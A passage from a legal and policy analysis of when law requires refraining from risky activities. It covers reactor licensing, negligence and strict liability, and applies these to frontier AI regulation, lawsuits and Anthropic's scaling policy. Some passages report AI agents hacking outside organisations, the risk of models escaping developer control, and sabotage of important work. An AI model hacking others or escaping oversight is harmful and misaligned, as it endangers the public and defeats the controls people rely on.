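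Congress reversed the order in 1990. The EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous pollutants in twenty years, partly because finding a pollutant dangerous could have drastic consequences for an industry. Under the 1990 law, the EPA first requires plants to match the emission cuts that the best-performing plants achieve. Within eight years, it must examine the remaining risk and tighten the standard if it doesn't protect public health with an ample margin of safety. An adequacy duty may protect fewer people than a weaker rule if officials are reluctant to trigger it. The 1990 law addresses this problem by requiring good safeguards immediately and having the EPA decide later whether they are good enough.

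### Rules under which best effort suffices

European machinery law comes close to treating a manufacturer's best effort as sufficient. Annex I of Directive 2006/42/EC sets mandatory health and safety requirements for machines such as saws, presses and lifting equipment. But if the state of the art makes the objectives of these requirements impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design and build the machine to approach them as far as possible. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the directive in January 2027, keeps this rule.

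The annex also sets the order in which a manufacturer must address hazards. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce them through the machine's design, for instance by removing a sharp edge. It must then add guards and other protection against the hazards that remain. Finally, it must tell users about any residual risk and whether they need training or protective equipment. Nothing in this sequence requires the manufacturer to abandon a machine because too much risk remains.

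The "state of the art" also depends on cost here. Under the directive's preamble, the requirements should be applied with discernment, taking account of technical and economic constraints. A manufacturer may therefore leave out a safeguard that exists but would make the machine far too expensive.

Authorities' powers go further than the manufacturer's duty. Under Article 11 of the directive, a country that finds a machine liable to endanger people must take it off the market, even if it carries the CE mark that declares it compliant. European law can therefore protect the public from risks that remain even with the best design, but it lets manufacturers sell first and relies on authorities to stop them later.

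This is easier to defend for a circular saw than for a reactor. One saw can injure only a few people, mostly the operator and people nearby, who can learn to recognise the danger. Inspectors can also learn from early accidents and withdraw that model of saw before it injures many more people.

### Negligence and the level of care

Licences and product rules apply before anyone is hurt. Liability law makes people pay afterwards, and the prospect of paying influences their choices. Its basic rule in most countries is negligence, under which a person who causes harm has to pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care.

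Reasonable care can require more than an industry's usual precautions. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the storm warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices. Under this rule, AI developers could not rely on common practice if better safeguards were available. But radios were cheap and effective, so the case does not settle what reasonable care requires when no available device would prevent the harm.

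Hand later expressed negligence as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under the formula, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so the relevant probability is the amount by which the precaution reduces it.

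Suppose a company's project has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $20 million. Because that $80 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, omitting it is negligent under the formula. Once the company has installed it, omitting a further safeguard that costs more than $20 million is not negligent under the formula, because only $20 million of expected loss remains.

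Now suppose that the project would earn the company $15 million after all its costs, including the safeguard, and that nobody else benefits. The remaining expected loss is $20 million, so the project makes society $5 million worse off on average. But under a negligence rule, a company that has taken reasonable care does not have to pay for the loss, so it goes ahead and keeps the $15 million. The table also shows the result under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

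| Company's choice | Expected value to society | Company's expected return under negligence | Company's expected return under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds without the safeguard | −$35 million | −$35 million | −$35 million |
| Builds with the safeguard | −$5 million | +$15 million | −$5 million |
| Does not build | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Negligence law gives an AI company a reason to buy safeguards but no reason to drop a project. The economist Steven Shavell explained this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) by separating the level of care from the level of activity. For a driver, care includes speed and attention, and activity is how much they drive. Even careful driving causes some accidents, and more driving causes more of them. Under a negligence rule, a driver who is always careful never has to pay for those accidents, so they have no reason to consider them when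 deciding whether to make another trip. A company's decision to build an AI system is likewise a choice about activity.

In principle, a court could apply Hand's formula to the activity itself. Giving up the project would cost $15 million and prevent $20 million of expected loss, so building it would be negligent. Courts seldom do this because they would have to know what the activity is worth. A judge who can find out whether a driver was speeding would still struggle to determine how many miles that driver should have covered in a year. The $15 million in the example would be just as hard to establish because a company that wants to build has an incentive to claim a larger benefit.

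In Shavell's analysis, strict liability works best where victims can do little to protect themselves. If injurers pay for all the harm, potential victims have less reason to limit their own exposure, and no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for care and activity at once. Shavell also found that the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less when only a firm's own customers are at risk and they understand the danger, since they will pay less for a dangerous product. This market pressure does not protect strangers, who buy nothing from the firm.

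Judges occasionally say that carrying on an activity at all can be negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had flown out of a ground in Manchester and hit a woman standing in the road. Lord Reid thought that a court should consider how likely such an injury was and how serious it could be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. If people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. This reasoning amounts to a duty to refrain under ordinary negligence law. The woman still lost, because batsmen had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years and the House of Lords considered the risk too small.

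In a later case, *Miller v Jackson* (1977), cricket balls kept landing on the property of a couple whose new house stood next to a village ground. The Court of Appeal held the cricket club liable in negligence and nuisance, but a majority refused to order it to stop playing. The couple received £400 in damages.

### Paying for harm that care cannot prevent

The law makes people who carry out some dangerous activities pay for the harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay for the flooding of a neighbour's mine when water escaped from his new reservoir, although he had not been personally careless. American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law,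 the rule applies only if the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

The first of these conditions almost exactly describes a hazard that the best precautions cannot make safe. The law lets the activity go ahead but makes the owner pay for the damage it causes. A blasting company does no legal wrong by blasting carefully, and it may continue if it can pay for all the damage and still make a profit.

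In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner used Shavell's distinction to decide when strict liability should apply. A railway tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. Posner explained that strict liability gives companies a reason to move a dangerous activity elsewhere, change it or do less of it, which matters when care is not enough to prevent accidents. This leak seemed to result from ordinary carelessness, which negligence law could deal with, so the court declined to apply strict liability to the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical.

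Strict liability would stop the project in the worked example only if the company could pay the full $10 billion. Suppose it has only $1 billion. Without the safeguard, its expected payment is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The safeguard would cut this to $2 million, saving $8 million, but would cost $50 million. The company would do better to build without it, for an expected return of $55 million. It would make the same choice under a negligence rule. Compulsory insurance can help, because it gives the insurer a reason to check the safeguards, but no insurer can cover an unlimited loss.

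Marburger also objects to relying on liability because it can only express harm to life and health as sums of money. That is fair when compensating people after an accident, but a company that plans by the same figures may decide that paying for injuries is cheaper than preventing them. Marburger concluded that the state could not fulfil its duty to protect life through liability alone, however strict, and that safety law has to set the standard in advance. Fault-based liability is also limited because a court needs an outside standard of safety before it can find that anyone fell below it.

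### Whether a product may be sold at all

In a product liability ruling of 16 June 2009 (VI ZR 107/08), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that a manufacturer must take every safety measure that is possible under the latest state of science and technology when it puts a product on the market, as long as the measure can reasonably be expected of it. Following industry custom is not enough. The claim came from a driver who said that a car's side airbags had gone off without a collision and caused a stroke.

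The BGH then turned to dangers that no design can remove. Deciding whether the manufacturer may sell such a product at all requires weighing the kind, extent and probability of these risks against the product's benefits. If the manufacturer may sell it, it generally has to warn users of the remaining dangers so that they can protect themselves or decide not to use the product. The court sent the case back for further findings on the airbags.

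So a manufacturer can use the best available design, print a clear warning and still be at fault for selling the product. This is a duty to refrain, but a weaker one than in the Kalkar decision, because a large enough benefit can justify a serious risk. Nobody has to approve the product in advance. The manufacturer weighs the benefit against the risk, and a court reviews that judgment only if somebody is hurt and sues.

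American law is more reluctant to condemn a whole type of product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a claim that a design is defective normally fails unless the claimant shows that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative. The Restatement leaves room for an exception for very dangerous products with little social value, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets at high speed, but courts have rarely used it.

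### Why the answers differ

The size of the worst possible accident partly explains this pattern. Legislators are most willing to require refusal in advance where one failure could harm thousands of people, because a court cannot remedy that harm with damages. The number of deaths cannot be the whole explanation, because cars kill far more people in Germany than its reactors ever did, and no German court has required the state to ban cars.

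How much people depend on a hazardous activity also matters. Britain could not do without coal in 1949, and factories cannot do without presses and saws, so a rule that stopped coal mining or the use of these machines whenever the best precautions could not make them safe would have been intolerable. Marburger makes the general point that lawmakers judging the risk of an activity must also count the risk of going without it. A new technology is easier to refuse before anyone depends on it, which favours deciding early.

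Whether the people at risk can consent may explain some of the remaining differences between regimes. A machine's operator can read the warning and wear gloves, but people who live near a reactor or chemical plant cannot choose how much risk to accept. The table shows which duty applies under each regime and the most likely reason for it.

| Regime | Duty it applies | If the best safeguards leave too much risk | What explains it |
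|---|---|---|---|
| German Atomic Energy Act, Kalkar decision (1978) | Adequacy duty | The authority must refuse the licence | One accident could be catastrophic, and the state has a constitutional duty to protect life |
| California's ban on new nuclear plants (1976) | Duty to refrain until waste disposal exists | Nobody may build a new plant | Waste would build up with nowhere to go, and the state could act only on economic grounds |
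| British workplace safety law, with HSE's limits | Best-practice duty in statute, adequacy duty in guidance | HSE would rule out the activity, except for special reasons | The test grew up in industries that the country needed, and HSE added a ceiling when it considered nuclear power |
| US Clean Air Act, as the court read it in *NRDC v EPA* (1987) | Adequacy duty, then best practice for the extra margin | Emissions must fall to the safe level, even if plants close | Congress had put public health first, and neighbours cannot avoid the air |
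| US Clean Air Act since 1990 | Best-practice duty, then an adequacy check | The EPA must tighten the standard later | The earlier approach produced very few standards |
| EU machinery rules | Best-practice duty | The manufacturer may sell, but authorities can withdraw the machine | Accidents are small, and users can learn about the danger |
| Negligence | Best-practice duty, limited by cost | The activity usually continues, and victims bear the loss | Courts can judge care more easily than the value of an activity |
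| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Duty to pay for harm | The activity continues for as long as the owner is willing to pay | Care cannot prevent the harm, but money can compensate for most of it |
| German product liability, airbag ruling (2009) | Best-practice duty, duty to warn, and an adequacy duty that depends on benefits | The manufacturer may not sell if the risks outweigh the benefits | Products vary too much for one fixed limit, and many of them also save lives |

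## What the law asks of AI developers

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model, so no official has to refuse a licence for an unsafe model as German authorities had to for an unsafe reactor. Developers decide for themselves, within limits that vary by jurisdiction. The EU's rules come close to an adequacy duty. American state laws mostly create disclosure duties, which require a developer to publish or report how it handles a danger but set no limit on the risk. Liability law can make a developer pay for harm afterwards. Campaigners and legislators in the United States are now trying to establish an outright duty to refrain.

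### The EU's acceptance test

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 sets extra duties for companies whose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not specify how far a company must mitigate, so the duty to mitigate could be either a best-practice duty or an adequacy duty.

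The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adopts the adequacy reading. The Code is voluntary, and developers may use other means to show that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

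A company that signs agrees to decide whether to proceed with a model as follows:

1. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use these tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that miss abilities and for safeguards that users get around.
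4. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The last step covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. In the worked case, a company with a limit of 0.1% could not go ahead at 1%, and repeating the assessment would not help until somebody invented a better safeguard. The step has no exception for a company that already uses the best safeguards known, or for one whose rivals are going ahead. Other developers' releases do matter for security, where the Code does not require a company to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

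Under the Code, the state of the art is usually the minimum effort, and the acceptance criteria determine whether that effort was enough. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods for model testing, risk modelling and risk estimation. According to the Code's introductory recitals, appropriate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art too, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk.

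The main weakness of this scheme is that each company writes its own acceptance criteria. A developer that wanted to release the model in the worked case could set its limit at 2%. It would have to justify that figure to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models and receives an unredacted copy of every signatory's framework. But the Code contains no maximum for the Office to compare it with, and companies may express their estimates in words such as "moderate". The framework as a whole must be state of the art, which should make it hard to defend a limit far laxer than everyone else's, unless the whole industry is lax.

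The tiers can also create a subtler problem by turning the adequacy test into a best-practice test. If a company writes that a model able to help novices make biological weapons is acceptable once it has filters, identity checks and monitoring, then "acceptable" means only that those safeguards are in place. Samwald and colleagues guard against this by requiring companies to justify how their tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. Before release, a company must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and how it decided to proceed. The Office can challenge the report, but the company does not have to wait for its approval.

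### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers if discussions are not enough.

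Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked companies whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about OpenAI's agents told journalists that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

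In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office was asking developers of the most advanced models about security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

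It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites think this puts testing outside the Act. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a laboratory test may not count as one. However, Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. If the lawyers are right, the Act would be weakest during development, when the danger of losing control begins, and a company's promise under the Code not to continue developing a model with unacceptable risk goes further than the law behind it.

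The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people work on general-purpose models by 2030.

### Disclosure laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

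Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not require the review to find the safeguards adequate. A company could publish a framework that requires its executives to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. If they followed that procedure, the company could release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

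However, SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk and the company releases one anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can avoid the penalty by weakening the promise before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore enforces an adequacy duty only while the developer chooses to keep one in its framework.

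New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *NY RAISE Act*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

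The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. In 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which contained a comparable ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

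| Law | What it requires for a dangerous model | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before taking effect |
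| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a framework and report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |

Both bans would have created an adequacy duty whose limit the developer did not write. Negligence law has long relied on the word "unreasonable", although the usual complaint is that it is too vague, since a company might learn only in court that its risk was too high. A regulator could have made the word more precise through guidance, as HSE did in Britain. The penalties changed as much as the duty did. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover under the EU Act is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

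Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York may go further and impose a best-practice duty. Governor Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

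### What "reasonable care" means when known care is not enough

A developer that complies with all these laws may still have to pay people whom its model harms. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that under existing American law, developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they do not use the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards against misuse. Their conclusion does not settle how the law would treat a developer that follows all these practices but releases a model that is still too dangerous.

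Under the usual approach to negligence, a developer that uses state-of-the-art safeguards has probably taken reasonable care, because nobody can point to a precaution that it missed. A claimant could argue instead that releasing the model was itself careless. Courts rarely accept this kind of argument about driving or blasting, but it is more promising for AI because a court can examine a single decision without working out how much AI development is worth to society. That decision was made on a known date by people who had test results and a written risk assessment.

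The developer's own safety framework might then be used as evidence against it. American courts often let juries hear that a company broke its internal rules, although this does not by itself prove negligence. A claimant could show, for example, that the company had set a risk limit of 0.1%, estimated the risk at 1% and gone ahead. The company therefore has a reason to write a vaguer framework, which is a good argument for having someone else set the limit.

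Bryan Choi defends the negligence approach in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). This approach focuses courts on whether the people who build and manage AI systems behaved responsibly. It also gives careful developers some protection when a user does something terrible with their model. But AI safety has few settled practices that a court could use to judge developers' conduct, so the standard of care may be low when the technology is most dangerous.

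Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to delay a model or do the missing safety research.

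Ordinary damages cannot make a developer take full account of the worst disasters, because no company could pay for them. Weil proposes charging the developer for those risks when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that a court can compensate, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a similar failure that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. If the developer had to pay $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred, its expected punitive payment would also be $1 billion. It would then have to take the disaster into account, even though nobody could collect damages for the disaster itself.

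Weil's proposal faces serious obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of harm, Weil's payment would be 100 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Critics can also argue that developers would pay for all the harm from AI while other people enjoyed most of the benefits, so strict liability might stop worthwhile models. That objection is stronger for a model that helps doctors than for one with a 1% chance of catastrophe.

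Even Weil's proposal would not amount to a duty to refrain, since a developer that was willing to pay could lawfully go ahead.

### Product liability and unknown defects

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, will apply a form of strict liability to software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in most American design cases, the claimant does not have to show that a safer design was available.

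Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew, so using the best safeguards may not be enough to qualify. EU countries may restrict or remove the defence.

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it. It therefore fails if a developer's tests show that users can get past its filters, even if no better filters exist. Knowledge gained after release also counts while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that runs a model on its own machines may lose the defence once researchers discover the problem. A developer that has given away the weights has less control and may have a better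 defence, although its decision is harder to reverse.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want the court to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

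Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that no reliable method of controlling these AI systems exists and that the companies know it. If that is true, following industry practice more closely would not remove the wrong, and the companies would have to stop. As evidence of what the companies know, the complaint quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk on the danger of AI. It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning weakens the case that compulsory insurance could make strict liability work.

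California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint names five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks
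- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or property of the public. This claim suits their purpose better than negligence because California courts weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct, and so can find an activity to be a nuisance even if the defendant carried it out carefully. The claim is also stronger if the defendant knew of the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was hazardous.

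The groups must first show that the companies' conduct has cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. The groups will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry over harm that is mostly still to come. Executives' warnings show that they take the danger seriously, but not how large it is. Even a judge who finds a nuisance could refuse to stop the activity, as the English court did with the cricket club, or order something narrower, such as outside supervision.

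No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

State governments have asked for more limited orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be a clear example of an adequacy duty, since OpenAI could develop these models only once its safeguards worked.

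Developers also face legal risk if they slow down together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". That claim concerns an agreement between competitors, so it doesn't give any company a reason to keep going rather than stop on its own.

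### A proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that includes an outright duty not to build or deploy. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The approval process would resemble the German reactor licence.

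The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would depend on what a system can do, regardless of how well its developer has controlled it. A company with a proven method of keeping the risk at one in a billion would still have to stop. Supporters can reply that nobody can currently prove the risk is that low, and that officials can test a model's abilities more easily than they can measure its residual risk. But these reasons support a ban that ends when the science improves, and Cappelletti describes this one as permanent.

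The definition is also very broad. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say the best existing models already meet that description. It separately covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger the sponsors emphasise. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

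Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it has not become law. Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but if the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again.

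## Promises to stop in AI developers' safety policies

American law mostly leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much, so the strictest limits on frontier models in the United States have been ones developers wrote themselves. Several developers promised to stop if their safeguards fell short. These promises were attempts to write an adequacy duty, and some were much firmer than others.

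### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more companies signed later. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to proceed with a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

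This is almost purely an adequacy duty. In the worked case, a signatory with a threshold of 0.1% would have to stop at 1%, no matter how hard it had tried or what its rivals were doing. The promise also covers development, so delaying a release would not be enough to keep it.

But the companies set their own thresholds, and they need to consult their governments only "as appropriate". They may also define a threshold partly by the safeguards in place, which can turn the promise to stop back into a promise to make an effort. Nobody enforces the promise. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and some missed that deadline by a long way. Williams and Freund count fewer developers with a framework than signed in Seoul.

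### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before the summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 assigned more dangerous models to higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures.

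Even the first version of Anthropic's policy had an exception for emergencies. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a rogue state or a similarly reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The exception did not cover ordinary commercial competition.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards (meant mainly for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons) and the company could not provide them at once, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model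 at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote in version 2.0 widened the exception for rivals. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards because its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make the case for regulation to the US government. This competitor clause was narrow, since it applied only if a particular rival had done something dangerous.

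Smaller revisions also loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees capable of theft made little difference to it. That may be right, but Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, and the timing shows how easily a company that writes its own limit can relax it just before it applies.

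### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the measures the company will take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy required the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, and that is now mainly a recommendation.

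The table shows the division in the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue strongly that neither users nor thieves of the weights become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
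| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security at level 4 on RAND's scale |
| Sabotage important work so that a later catastrophe becomes much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the systems will not do this |
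| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results | Argue strongly that even state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The recommendations amount to an adequacy duty, since a developer that could not make the argument would fall short however good its safeguards were. Anthropic's own plans mostly describe what it will try to do and what it will disclose. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for the known weapons and for sabotage. For AI that automates research, it wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

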